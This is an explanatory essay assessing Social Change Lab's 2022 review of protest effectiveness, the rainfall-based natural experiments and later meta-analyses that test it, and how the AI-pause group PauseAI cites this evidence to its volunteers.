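# Social Change Lab's review of protest effectiveness and its use in AI safety activism

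## What the review asked, how it graded evidence and what it found

*Protest Movements: How Effective Are They?* is a 2022 report on how large protest movements affect votes, public opinion, public discourse and policy. James Ozden and Sam Glover wrote it for Social Change Lab, a small British non-profit that researches social movements, after six months of reading studies, polling the public and interviewing academics and policymakers. This outcomes review has a companion, the success-factors report, on why some movements succeed and others fail. Ozden and Glover concluded that most protest movements achieve little, but that a small share may achieve enough to justify funding a range of them. They were thinking mainly of climate change and animal welfare. Campaigners on artificial intelligence have since used the findings, notably PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 that calls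 for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems. How far the findings apply to this young and much smaller movement depends first on what Ozden and Glover measured and how they graded the evidence.

### Origins and intended readers

Social Change Lab came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence, and often arithmetic, to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Ozden founded it in 2021 to look for "the best ways to accelerate positive social change", a phrase Sinclair quoted from its website in the newspaper interview *James Ozden*. He had spent three years in protest movements, as director of Animal Rebellion and working on strategy for the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Glover came from a master's degree in comparative politics. The two men introduced Social Change Lab to effective altruists in March 2022. They wrote that neither of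 them was an academic, that they were the only full-time staff, and that their grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects within effective altruism, would run out that summer.

Ozden and Glover wrote for philanthropists, who need to know whether a pound given to a protest group does more than a pound given to a conventional charity, and for the movement itself, which might run better campaigns if it knew the social science. Early on, they interviewed grantmakers at eight institutions within effective altruism, for 30 to 60 minutes each, partly to learn what sort of evidence would persuade them. The grantmakers disagreed a good deal. Those who funded animal causes leaned towards case studies, because academics had written so little about animal protest. Writing for this audience helps to explain why the outcomes review mixes so many methods and why it contains a cost-effectiveness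 figure, which an academic review of protest would be unlikely to include.

Ozden gave up the directorship in September 2023, according to *Social Change Lab*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. The organisation has continued to study protest. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of arguing for protest rights in a trial with 3,493 UK adults. Only the texts showing that protest works increased the share of people who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the increase was two percentage points. The claim that protest works is therefore useful to campaigners whether or not it is true, which is one more reason to look closely at how anyone grades the evidence for it.

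### Why study the unusual movements

Ozden and Glover focused mainly on Western democracies, in practice the United States, the United Kingdom and other Western European countries. Most of the movements they covered date from the 1990s or later, though they included several papers on the American civil rights movement. They looked mostly at movements with at least 1,000 people actively involved. This count includes people who donate or attend meetings as well as demonstrators, so a movement could meet the threshold with fewer than 1,000 demonstrators.

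Social Change Lab said it wanted to learn what impact protests can have, rather than what impact most of them will have. This focus rests on an argument about funding. In *How effective are protests?*, a post on his own blog, Ozden called protest "massively hits-based" and compared the funder of movements to a venture capitalist, who expects most investments to fail and profits from the rare one that returns many times its cost.

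The argument for funding protest movements depends on how often they succeed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one movement in 50 wins something worth 200 times what it cost and the other 49 win nothing. A funder who backs all 50 gets back four times the outlay. If only one in 500 wins, a funder who backs all 500 gets back just 40% of the outlay. Ozden and Glover left estimating the success rate for future work, but they guessed that the most effective movements might be at least ten times as effective as an ordinary one. Ozden also admitted that nobody could yet tell in advance which movements would succeed, so he hesitated to recommend any protest group to donors and preferred training, incubators and research.

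The outcomes review can support the claim that protest has sometimes had effects of a given size, but predicting what the next protest group will achieve also requires knowing how often such groups succeed, which the review doesn't report.

### Methods and the weight on each

The literature review provides most of the evidence. Researchers can almost never run randomised trials of real protests, because they can't assign a march to one town and withhold it from another. Ozden and Glover looked instead for experiments, in which participants typically read a news story about a protest and then answer questions, and for natural experiments, in which chance events determine who is exposed to a protest, so that its effect can be estimated. They also included observational studies that had a careful strategy for separating cause from coincidence. This review and the parallel one on success factors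 covered more than 60 papers. Much of this research was new. Dickens noted in *Do Protests Work? A Critical Review* (2025) that a 2018 review of protest by Animal Charity Evaluators cited no natural experiments, and that only one had appeared by then.

When asked how they had found their papers, the authors said they had used a mix of methods and had not searched systematically, because they mainly wanted an overview of the research for themselves. A systematic search follows a written procedure that others can repeat, and is meant to find papers with unremarkable or negative results as well as the famous ones.

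Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around a campaign by the British climate group Just Stop Oil. The surveys showed no backfire effect (protest reducing support for its own cause).

In interviews, academics and movement experts told Ozden and Glover that a large protest can be a credible signal of what the public thinks, and that public opinion weighs heavily in policymaking. Protesting takes time and effort, which may be why politicians learn something from a crowd that they don't learn from a petition. Some policymakers believed that most protest movements have little impact, but they also identified a small number with significant effects on UK policy, mainly in animal welfare and climate change. This matches Ozden and Glover's own view that many movements fail and a few succeed. However, the interviewees can't easily observe a protest's influence.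 An official may not know why a minister changed course, or may prefer not to credit a protest.

The last method was a case study of Extinction Rebellion with an estimate of its cost-effectiveness.

To combine all this, the authors scored each answer from 1 to 5 and gave it a confidence level, also from 1 to 5. They used stars to show how much each method had influenced their answer, with one star for low weight, two for moderate and three for high. They set the stars by how robust a method was, how many movements it covered, how directly it addressed the question and what other limitations it had. A method's weight could vary by question, so the same interviews could count for more on policy than on votes. Polling got one star, and Ozden called it their weakest form of evidence. The authors assigned the stars by judgement, without a formula, but readers can use them to see which methods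 each conclusion relies on.

### Findings by outcome

The first public draft of the literature review, from March 2022, gave each claim a confidence rating. The table shows those ratings beside the effect sizes reported in March and August.

| Claim about protest | Size of effect reported | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can have significant short-term impacts | No single figure | Strong |
| It can be effective in North America and Western Europe | No single figure | Strong |
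| It can affect votes and elections | 1–6 percentage points (August); 2–5% (literature review) | Medium |
| It can influence public opinion | 2–10% (August); 2–5% in natural experiments (literature review) | Medium |
| It can influence public discourse and media narratives | Up to ten times the earlier interest in Black Lives Matter ideas | Medium |
| It can influence policy | None | Low (mixed evidence) |
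| It can influence policymakers' beliefs | None | Low (little evidence) |
| It can be effective in the Global South | None | Low (little evidence) |
| It can have significant long-term impacts on opinion and discourse | None | Low (little evidence) |

The August summary reports vote shifts of roughly 1 to 6 percentage points across four protest movements, all from natural experiments. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* gives a narrower range of 2–5% and describes such effects as somewhat small but significant in politics. That description is fair, because a two-point shift is enough to decide many elections, although it would not change the result for a cause that starts 20 points behind.

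The August range of 2–10% for changes in public opinion needs more care, because it pools natural experiments with laboratory-style ones and omits the null results. In the literature review, natural experiments found changes of 2–5%, while laboratory-style experiments found anything from no change to more than 5%. Experiments also differed on the direction of the effect. Ozden described one, *The Activist's Dilemma*, in which reading about extreme protests lowered support for the protesters' goals, and another, by Bugden in 2020, in which climate civil disobedience raised support slightly. The Climate Advocacy Lab's entry for Ozden and Glover's *Protest movements* gave the lower figure, a swing of 2–5% of the population, which is the safer one to remember. Some studies suggested that protest changes attitudes, others that it amplifies preferences people already hold, and the literature had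 not settled which explains such a swing.

In the review, "discourse" means how prominent an issue is and how much coverage it gets. The main example is Black Lives Matter. A year after most of the protests, interest in ideas the movement had put forward was still up to ten times its pre-protest level. This is evidence of attention and only indirectly of agreement, because a tenfold rise can start from a very low base and people also look up ideas they dislike.

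Campaigners most want to know whether protest changes policy, but the evidence there is thinner. Most of the papers the review found pointed to positive effects, defined as movement towards the protesters' aims, whether or not those aims were good. But there were few papers, some showed negligible impact, and results depended heavily on political structures and existing public opinion. The evidence on long-term effects is rated low because the study designs that can separate cause from coincidence almost always measure effects soon after a protest. Hardly any studies had measured whether the effects last, and none had shown that they fade.

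### The Extinction Rebellion estimate

In the outcomes review, Ozden and Glover estimated that Extinction Rebellion may have averted between 0.1 and 71 tonnes of CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent, the common unit for greenhouse gases) per pound spent on advocacy, with a median of 8. That works out to between £10 and about 1.4p per tonne averted, or 12.5p at the median. The top of the range is 710 times the bottom. Ozden and Glover called this estimate their most uncertain finding and asked readers to treat it with caution.

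In March 2022 Social Change Lab was still citing preliminary work from 2021 that put the figure at 16 tonnes per pound, but within months it had halved the median estimate. The earlier figure would have made protest twelve times as cost-effective as the Clean Air Task Force, then the climate charity that effective altruists recommended most highly.

Any such figure has to credit one group with some share of a country's climate policy, and no natural experiment measures that share. Social Change Lab relied on timing instead. YouGov's polling showed the proportion of Britons naming the environment as the country's most important issue rising by perhaps ten points within months, around the time of Extinction Rebellion's protests. Social Change Lab conceded in the launch post that this timing could not establish a cause. Ozden had also worked for Extinction Rebellion, the organisation he was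 assessing. And Extinction Rebellion attracted study because it had become famous, so even a correct figure would describe a group chosen after it had succeeded. Ozden more or less conceded this point about later donations when he told a reader in August 2022 that disruptive climate protest had become less useful in the UK than three or four years before, because concern about the climate was already high.

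### Counting studies

The review rated its confidence as low when there were up to two supporting studies or the evidence was mixed, medium when there were three to six supporting studies, and strong when there were seven or more. Social Change Lab said in a footnote that these cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary.

A rule like this favours vague claims. Any paper that finds an effect on votes, opinion or media coverage also supports the claim that protest can have short-term impacts, so studies from every other row count towards that claim and it is rated strong. Only a few papers count towards each of the narrower, more useful claims.

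A commenter named Jacob, who had spent about three hours with the research, raised a more basic objection under the August post. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. So if 1,000 studies tested something that has no effect, about 50 would look like successes, and seven would have been enough for the top rating.

Ozden replied that the wording was misleading. He said that he and Glover had meant the percentage of relevant papers that supported a claim, and that they had looked for papers on both sides. They had found five sound studies on voting. Four showed significant positive effects, and the fifth showed significant effects in some contexts and negligible ones in others. He counted that as five out of five and calculated the chance of five false positives in a row as 0.05^5, which he gave as 0.0003%.

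His calculation is off by a factor of ten, which understates his own case. The correct product is 0.0000003125, or about 0.00003%, roughly one in three million. Even if the mixed study counts as a failure, the chance of four or more false positives among five studies is only about 0.003%.

But these sums assume that the five studies are the only ones anybody ran. That assumption fails if there is publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find none. If researchers ran 200 studies of a useless intervention, a standard two-sided test would by chance show a significant benefit in about five and a significant harm in about five more. If journals published only the five showing a benefit, a reader who collected every published paper would find five successes out of five, and a result calculated to have a one-in-three-million chance would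 be the expected one. Ozden acknowledged in the same reply that there was "obviously" some publication bias here, but the calculation didn't account for it.

It is hard to believe that 95 abandoned studies of protest and voting exist, because each would need a lucky accident of history and months of work. It is much easier to believe that a researcher might try several elections, outcomes and ways of drawing the comparison, then write up the version that worked. If that habit raised a single study's false-positive rate from 5% to 50%, five out of five studies would find an effect by chance about 3% of the time, far more often than one in three million. Studies that share a method can also share its mistakes, in which case their probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. And where the effect is real, selecting only significant results will tend to exaggerate its size. So Ozden had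 a good answer to the objection about a thousand useless studies, but a much weaker one to the worry that the true effect on votes is smaller than 2–5%.

Grading evidence by the percentage of papers that support a claim also has problems. A claim with only one paper scores 100% if that paper supports it. The percentage also means little unless the search found all the relevant papers, which an unsystematic search can't guarantee. Jacob pointed out that the printed rule set thresholds by the number of papers, and counted only studies that the two reviewers judged methodologically robust. That condition keeps out bad papers, but the rule still gives a large, precise study the same weight as a small, noisy one.

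### Selection, and what the percentages meant

Jacob next objected to the phrase "unusually influential protest movements". Choosing cases by their influence and then measuring that influence is selecting on the outcome, and on the most cynical reading, the reviewers had thrown out every study that showed no effect. Ozden denied this. He wrote that they had excluded nothing for a null or negative result, and that the evidence was skewed towards big movements because academics study what is interesting and publishable. He added that there were almost no studies of small protests, although most protests are small. Jacob accepted the explanation. It clears the reviewers of cherry-picking, but the evidence is still skewed towards big movements, and the effects of ordinary small protests remain largely unmeasured.

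They also argued over what the confidence levels meant. Social Change Lab had written that its 1-to-5 scale "can also be interpreted as 0-100% confidence intervals", but statisticians use that term for a range of values for an effect, such as 1 to 8 points, calculated at a stated level of confidence. Ozden explained that the lab had meant the probability that the answer it highlighted, out of five options, was right. For policy, the lab put that probability at 40–60%, meaning it considered its answer about as likely to be wrong as right.

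Jacob then noticed a flaw in the labels. Somebody who knows nothing should give each of five answers a 20% chance, so the further a figure falls below 20%, the more certain it is that the answer is *wrong*. Yet the review labelled the whole bottom fifth of the scale "highly uncertain". A best guess could never belong in that band, because the most likely of five answers always has a probability of at least 20%. Jacob suggested ordinary intervals instead, such as an effect on votes of 1 to 8 points with 90% confidence. Ozden thought this was mostly a matter of presentation, and noted that at least four other people had found the scale helpful. He was probably right about the policy finding, since giving 40–60% to one of five answers at least expresses modest belief clearly. But an interval, unlike a highlighted box, would have shown a funder how small the effect might be.

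Jacob and Ozden never agreed on a fourth point, whether the polls could distinguish real changes of opinion from people giving the answer they thought respectable. Jacob came to trust parts of the work somewhat more, but still thought its conclusions were overconfident given its methods. Ozden thought the report should shift a reader's view by a minor to moderate amount, and did not expect it to turn a sceptic into an enthusiast.

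## Natural experiments on protest and later checks of the review

People protest most where a cause is already popular or becoming so. If a town holds a big march and later votes for what the marchers wanted, the march may have won votes, or a shift in local opinion may have produced both. Researchers can adjust for income, race and past elections, but not for a change in opinion that nobody measured. A correlation between protest and support is therefore weak evidence that protest works, even if it appears in many places. To get stronger evidence, researchers need something that changes the size of a protest and has no other connection with local politics, and they usually use rain.

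### The rainfall method, step by step

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues studied the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined its first big nationwide rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for tax returns. The date was fixed in advance, so organisers couldn't wait for good weather.

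The researchers first sorted 2,758 counties by whether at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day, which it did in 588. Counties that are usually wetter may also vote differently, so they compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain at that time of year, where which ones got rain that day was close to random.

Next they checked that rain reduced attendance. On average, 0.16% of a county's population attended a rally, and rain cut that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.

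Then they compared votes in the November 2010 elections to the House of Representatives. Where it had rained on the rallies a year and a half earlier, Republican votes were lower by 1.04% of the population, and the party's share of the vote was 1.55 percentage points lower. Democratic votes barely changed, which suggests that the rallies mostly brought out Republicans who would otherwise not have voted. But people in dry districts were also about six points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly.

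The last step is to divide the lost votes by the lost protesters. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives roughly 12.7. Madestam and colleagues used unrounded figures and got 12.59 extra Republican votes per extra protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. This estimate is valid only if rain affected votes solely by changing how many people attended the rallies. Rain might also make a rally less inspiring to attendees or reduce its press coverage. In that case the rallies would still have mattered, but 12.59 would be the wrong estimate of the effect of one more protester.

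The high estimate of a dozen votes per protester is more believable given what happened between the rallies and the election. Dry counties had 13% more local Tea Party organisers in 2010 and drew about twice the crowd to that year's rallies. Members of Congress from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative lobby group scored in 2010. The voting result is causal evidence about what policymakers do, on which the outcomes review had little evidence.

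Rain falls on whole regions at once, so 2,758 counties provide far less information than 2,758 independent observations would, and an analysis that ignores this can find effects that aren't there. To check for this, Madestam and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with rainfall from 627 rainy April days between 1980 and 2008, when no rallies took place. For the Republican vote share, 3.7% of these dates gave a more negative result than the real one, and 9.1% gave a larger result in either direction. The usual formula would put the second figure at about 2.5%, which overstates the certainty of the finding. Taken alone, the vote-share result is suggestive. The evidence is stronger when their measures of voting are averaged, because only 1.2% of placebo dates then gave a larger effect. Rain on the day of the rallies also failed to predict how counties had voted in 2008, as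 it should if the method works.

Rain can affect politics in other ways. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) listed 194 possible violations of the assumption that weather affects an outcome only through the channel being studied, and calculated that plausible side effects are often large enough to overturn published results. This is a serious problem for the method, but less so for the Tea Party study. It is hard to see how else one rainy day would change an election 18 months later, and any effect that rain has on an ordinary April day should have shown up on the placebo dates.

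### Four more natural experiments

In April 2025 Michael Dickens, who writes for an effective altruist audience, checked whether the best studies he could find supported the outcomes review. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US, the campaign's American counterpart, in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. He included only natural experiments with real-world outcomes. Ozden and Glover had relied on five studies of voting. Dickens dropped two as observational, one on the Ku Klux Klan and one on elections in 30 European countries. He kept the Tea Party study and two others, on civil rights and Black Lives Matter, and added newer ones on the Women's March and Earth Day.

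People often cite two results from Omar Wasow's civil rights study together, although they rest on different designs. Wasow compared similar counties with and without protests and found that nonviolent protest in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote. This comparison can't rule out that protesters gathered where opinion was already moving. He used rain as a natural experiment only for violent protest, which lowered the Democratic vote among white voters by 5.56 points. Ratner, in *The Power of Protest Part I*, described a smaller loss of roughly 2% in counties that were 90% white and had violent protests nearby. White voters mostly heard about the violence through white-run news organisations.

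*Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed George Floyd's death in May 2020. By their current estimate, an extra 1% of a county's population protesting raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.3 points. But when they ran placebo tests on nine periods without mass protests, six gave statistically significant results. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, before Floyd's death, appeared to affect the election almost as much as rain during the protests. They suggested that this was because wet spells tend to cluster, making April rain a partial proxy for June rain. Dickens thought this possible but wasn't convinced, and left the study out of his calculations. Leaving it out seems right, also because these protests went on for weeks during a pandemic, when rain could have changed much besides attendance, so Mellon's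 objection applies more strongly here.

In the published version of the study, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall but also compared how the vote changed over time in counties with and without protests. The Democratic share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points more in counties with at least one protest, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact on US politics* (2025). They found an initial conservative backlash, followed by a shift towards the Democrats. The failed placebo tests don't apply to this second design, but it assumes that the vote in the two groups of counties would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is hard to be sure of in 2020.

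For the Women's March of January 2017, rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the combination of weather measures that predicted it best. Where the weather favoured the march, women candidates gained 2.48 points in the 2018 House elections (rescaled by Dickens to be comparable with the effect of rain versus no rain), and turnout rose by 0.41 points. Dickens saw no obvious flaw in the method but was wary of its added complexity, which makes flaws harder to spot.

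The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, gives the cleanest result. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) compared places that had rain that day with places that stayed dry. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, support for environmental protection was higher in the dry places, by 1.67 points among people who had been under 20 in 1970 and by 0.90 points among everyone, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Dry places also had fewer birth defects a decade later. Rain on other days predicted neither outcome, and hundreds of placebo tests gave no sign of error. The evidence on pollution was weaker, because only carbon monoxide, of five contaminants, changed significantly.

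Ozden and Glover's outcomes review found hardly any evidence on the long-term effects of protest. The Earth Day study adds some by examining attitudes up to 23 years later. It therefore tests one of the claims that the review rated low, although Dickens wrote that none of the natural experiments did.

### Dickens's pooled estimate and his verdict

Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies reported results that Dickens could put on a common scale and was willing to trust. Combining them gave an estimated gain of 11.95 percentage points in vote share for every 1% of the population that protests (not 11.95 votes per protester). The standard error was 4.00, so the true figure is probably between about 4 and 20. Protests rarely draw 1% of the population. At the Tea Party's average attendance of 0.16%, the estimate implies a gain of about 1.9 points.

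Dickens's pooled estimate of 11.95 is a weighted average of 18.81 for Republicans and 9.62 for women candidates of either party, so it isn't the effect of any one movement. It also ignores how neighbouring counties influence each other. In an earlier version of the Black Lives Matter paper, Klein Teeselink and Melios concluded that the conventional calculation overstates the effect about threefold for this reason. Without their correction, their own estimate would be 11.9 instead of 3.3, almost the same as Dickens's. Dickens replied that campaigners want to know the whole effect of a protest, including its effect on the county next door. This is reasonable for a nationwide wave of protests, but it makes 11.95 a poor guide to what a single local protest would achieve.

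Dickens also tested how publication bias might change the result by pairing each real study with an invented one of the same precision that found no effect. The estimate fell to 6.43, with a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this large about one time in nine. He called the approach deliberately conservative. The drop is not evidence of bias, since adding as many zeros as there are studies roughly halves any average. But only two unpublished null results would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

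The estimated effect depended heavily on whether protests were violent. Dickens pooled the effects of weather on vote share, using Earth Day attitudes as a stand-in for votes, and found an average gain of 1.59 points for peaceful protest. Adding Wasow's result for violent protest cut the average to 1.06 points and made it statistically insignificant. A direct test found that the peaceful and violent results differed by more than chance would explain, so he kept them separate.

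Dickens concluded that the outcomes review's summary claims held up, but that Ozden and Glover had overstated some of the supporting evidence. They reported that an extra 1% of the population protesting for Black Lives Matter raised the Democratic vote share by 5.6 points, but the current version of the paper gives 3.3. They may have taken their figure from a 2021 version that Dickens couldn't get. They treated the result as causal despite the failed placebo tests, and wrote that Wasow's matched counties "mimic an experiment", which matching can't do. They left out Wasow's rainfall result on violence. They also used causal language for the European study's finding, which was purely observational and appeared only in Western Europe, after the full set of 30 countries had shown no relationship.

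These corrections weaken the review more than the verdict suggests. Ozden had defended the review by counting all five voting studies in its favour. Two of the five are observational, one failed its placebo tests, and the part of Wasow's study that used rain found that violent protest lost votes. That leaves only the Tea Party study as a sound natural experiment in which peaceful protest won votes. The Women's March and Earth Day studies partly make up for this, but Ozden and Glover hadn't included them.

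The review's figure of 2–5% for votes also looks too high, since none of these natural experiments supports a gain of five points. Dickens called the figure fair as an optimistic expectation because the experiments ranged from 1.55% to 5.54%, but the top of that range appears to be Wasow's result for violent protest, which was a loss of votes. The gains from peaceful protest run from 1.55 to 2.7 points, and the 2.7 comes from the Black Lives Matter study that Dickens excluded. Rain only halved the Tea Party crowds, so the full effect of those rallies may have been nearer three points.

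Dickens put a 90% probability on protests working in certain contexts. In a comment, he gave his own meta-analysis perhaps 75% and said that much of his remaining confidence came from weaker kinds of evidence. He hadn't fixed his method in advance, had little experience of meta-analysis, and didn't rerun the analysis on any of the three public datasets. He checked the reported numbers for digit patterns typical of invented data and found none. Every protest in his set was large, nationwide and American, and he left open whether the results would apply to small protests or those with more radical demands.

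### Fourteen protest waves

*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), by the economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, starts with protests instead of published studies. It uses a database of some 110,000 protests and similar events in the United States between January 2017 and May 2022, nearly all that took place. Gethin and Pons picked out 14 sudden surges in protest, on subjects including race, guns, immigration, climate and women's rights. The largest, the first Women's March, drew over four million people, and the two smallest each had a recorded attendance below 30,000. Because Gethin and Pons chose movements by the growth in protest and not by success, their sample avoids the selection problem in the outcomes review.

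The estimates here come from the paper's April 2024 version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*. Gethin and Pons made three comparisons:

- **Before and after.** They tracked national opinion around the start of each movement. This can pick up effects that spread through the news, but it can't separate the protests from whatever set them off.
- **Before and after, for planned protests only.** They repeated this for six movements that no particular event had triggered, such as the 2019 Climate Strike and the four Women's Marches.
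- **Difference-in-differences.** They compared the change in counties that had protests with the change in counties that had none.

Protests produced a burst of tweets and Google searches, which faded within about two weeks. Opinions hardly changed. Across all movements, the share of people giving liberal answers on the relevant issues rose by 0.8 points nationally, but for the planned protests the rise was close to zero. The county comparison also found no effect on opinion, and was precise enough to rule out an average shift of more than one point in policy views. On average, protests also did not change how many people would consider voting for Donald Trump.

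Black Lives Matter was the exception. After Floyd's death, liberal views on race rose by about four points nationally, and the share of people who would consider voting for Trump fell by two or three. But in the county comparison, the rise was only one or two points, and it disappeared once Gethin and Pons adjusted for differences in politics, race and education between counties. They couldn't rule out that the killing and its coverage, rather than the protests, had changed minds. Size doesn't explain the exception, since three of the other movements drew more people.

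In the revised version, Gethin and Pons added official election results and the bills that politicians proposed and passed. They again found minimal effects except for Black Lives Matter, which increased Democratic support and legislative activity on race. They found backlash only where protests turned violent. They took this as a sign that rule-breaking protest achieves more than orderly demonstration, but one movement is weak evidence for that conclusion. They had not published the paper in a journal by May 2026, when the economics index IDEAS still listed it as a working paper.

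### Why the two reviews disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the designs can detect different effects. The rainfall method and the county comparison both measure differences between places, so neither can detect a protest that changes minds equally across the whole country, for instance through television. The national before-and-after comparison can, and Gethin and Pons used it to rule out a change of more than one point in willingness to vote for Trump. Their county comparison was less precise on this question and ruled out only changes above three points, so it could have missed an effect the size of the Tea Party's.

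Most of the survey evidence in Gethin and Pons covers the weeks and months after a protest, so it could miss slower effects. The Tea Party's gains came after a year and a half of local organising, and Earth Day's effects appeared years later in people who had been children or teenagers at the time. The revised paper's election results partly address this objection, but not for delayed effects on children.

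Rain has a clear advantage for natural experiments because nobody chooses where it falls. Activists tend to protest in friendly places, which would normally make protest look more effective than it is, so finding no effect despite this bias is some evidence against an effect. However, a county that is already very liberal has less room to become more so.

The two reviews conflict over the Women's March, which carries about three quarters of the weight in Dickens's pooled estimate. Gethin and Pons count it among the movements with no consistent effect. They could both be right, because Dickens's result concerns votes for women candidates, while Gethin and Pons's concerns opinions about gender equality and voting intentions. But a march that helped women candidates without changing what people think about women would be a narrower success than the pooled figure suggests. Dickens excluded Black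 Lives Matter, which is the only success Gethin and Pons found. A reader who applied both reviews' standards would therefore find no confirmed effect on opinion from any of the 14 waves. The Tea Party and Earth Day would remain as evidence that a large protest can have lasting effects of a point or two, but not that most do.

Studies of single movements continue to be more favourable. The *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* by the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest, includes two from Germany. In one, local Fridays for Future protests raised the Green vote by 2.16% in 2021. In the other, people were 1.2% more likely to report concern about the climate in the fortnight after a protest. Gethin and Pons cite several papers in which protest helped the party closest to the protesters, including an early version of Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues' (2024) work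 on the same German movement. Studies of single movements are mostly positive while the result across 14 movements is mostly null, as one would expect if researchers prefer to study movements that seem to have mattered.

The most recent weather study, *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026), compared scheduled right-wing protests that fell on pleasant and unpleasant days across 10,000 German municipalities between 2015 and 2019. Good weather brought bigger crowds and more media attention, and raised the probability of hate crimes by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the offenders were known extremists with earlier offences who acted alone. Like the Tea Party protests, these protests seem to have mobilised people who already agreed with them, an effect that a survey of average opinion could easily miss.

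## How PauseAI and its allies use the evidence

PauseAI tells its volunteers that protest works, with far fewer reservations than Ozden and Glover had. Joep Meindertsma started the group as an online chat server, and it now has national groups in more than 15 countries. It wants an international treaty to stop companies from building more powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to make it provably safe and keep it under democratic control. PauseAI's *FAQ* says almost all of today's AI would stay legal. PauseAI US has its own leaders and approach.

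PauseAI's protesters agree to a code of conduct that forbids physical and verbal aggression and holds them responsible for obeying the law. PauseAI warns that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". The group also rules out peaceful lawbreaking, unlike climate groups such as Just Stop Oil, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025).

PauseAI explains "why protesting works" on its page for protest organisers. Some of its reasons are about the volunteers, such as meeting people who share their worries. It also makes four factual claims that the outcomes review can help test.

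### "Can and often will"

PauseAI writes that protests "can and often will positively influence" public opinion, voting, corporate behaviour and policy. Ozden and Glover, who studied all four, had medium confidence that protest can affect opinion and votes, and low confidence that it can affect policy. A single good example is enough to show that protest "can" have an effect. Dickens made a similar point when he defended the review's broadest claims.

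PauseAI's "often" is a claim about how frequently protests succeed, and it conflicts with the review. Ozden and Glover thought that most protest movements have little success in achieving their aims. Gethin and Pons also provide evidence against "often", since they found a consistent effect in only one of 14 protest waves.

PauseAI often protests outside AI companies, so corporate behaviour matters more to it than to most campaigns. Ozden and Glover discussed corporate behaviour but gave it no confidence rating. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026), the group's fullest case for itself, contains its best example. PauseAI's British chapter organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. The press coverage revealed that the company had not given the UK's AI Security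 Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests that the letter may have helped, but Google may have had other reasons, and a letter signed by policymakers differs from a street protest.

On policy, da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians often accept the case for controlling AI but have no reason to act on it. They say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They therefore use protests as "signalling devices" to show how many voters care and how much. Ozden and Glover had one piece of evidence for this mechanism that PauseAI could use. Belgian members of parliament who saw news reports about a protest rated its issue as more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and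 were more likely to say they would act. Their position and intended action shifted by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, as read from the graph. That is a small effect on stated intentions, and the evidence does not show what the politicians later did.

### Support for peaceful protest

PauseAI also claims that "by far most people" support peaceful protest. That may well be true of peaceful protest in general, but Social Change Lab's polling shows that it isn't true of every peaceful protest. After Just Stop Oil's nonviolent blockades in April 2022, 18% of people in the UK supported the protests and 56% opposed them. Even among 2019 Labour voters, only about a third supported them, and among Conservative voters one in 20 did.

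A lawful PauseAI rally would probably be less unpopular than the blockade of an oil depot. But a protest's popularity matters less to a campaign than its effect on support for the cause.

### The 2022 polls and the backfire effect

PauseAI now writes that there is "no evidence" for a backfire effect unless a protest is violent. In an earlier version of the page, it stated flatly that no such effect exists.

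The 2022 polls are Social Change Lab's main evidence on how disruptive protest affects public support for a cause. That April, Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion blocked refineries and oil depots, and activists glued themselves to government buildings. YouGov surveyed UK adults on 29 March, before the protests began, and then on 9 and 19 April, with almost entirely new respondents each time. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* (2022) compared the first and last surveys. Average support for Just Stop Oil's goals, which the questions described without naming the group, went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The margin of error ran from a fall of 0.03 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10, so if national support fell at all by 19 April, it fell very little. Concern about climate change didn't change either.

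The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but this is weak evidence of mobilisation. The underlying change in average willingness had a p-value of 0.02 before Social Change Lab corrected for testing several outcomes and 0.09 afterwards, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A major United Nations climate report and a new British energy strategy also came out between the first two surveys. Social Change Lab calculated that the 2.6-point rise represented 1.7 million people, which seems to include children. Among the UK's roughly 53 million adults, it would be about 1.4 million.

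Low awareness of the protests and the timing of the surveys limit what the polls can show about backfire. The war in Ukraine dominated the news, and Google searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at 3% of Extinction Rebellion's earlier peak. By the last survey, 38% of respondents had heard nothing about Just Stop Oil's protests, so the national average would understate any backlash among those who had. A reader also asked whether a few days was too soon to see a backlash. Social Change Lab replied that some sign of one should have appeared at the height of the disruption, but conceded that its surveys would have missed anything that developed weeks later.

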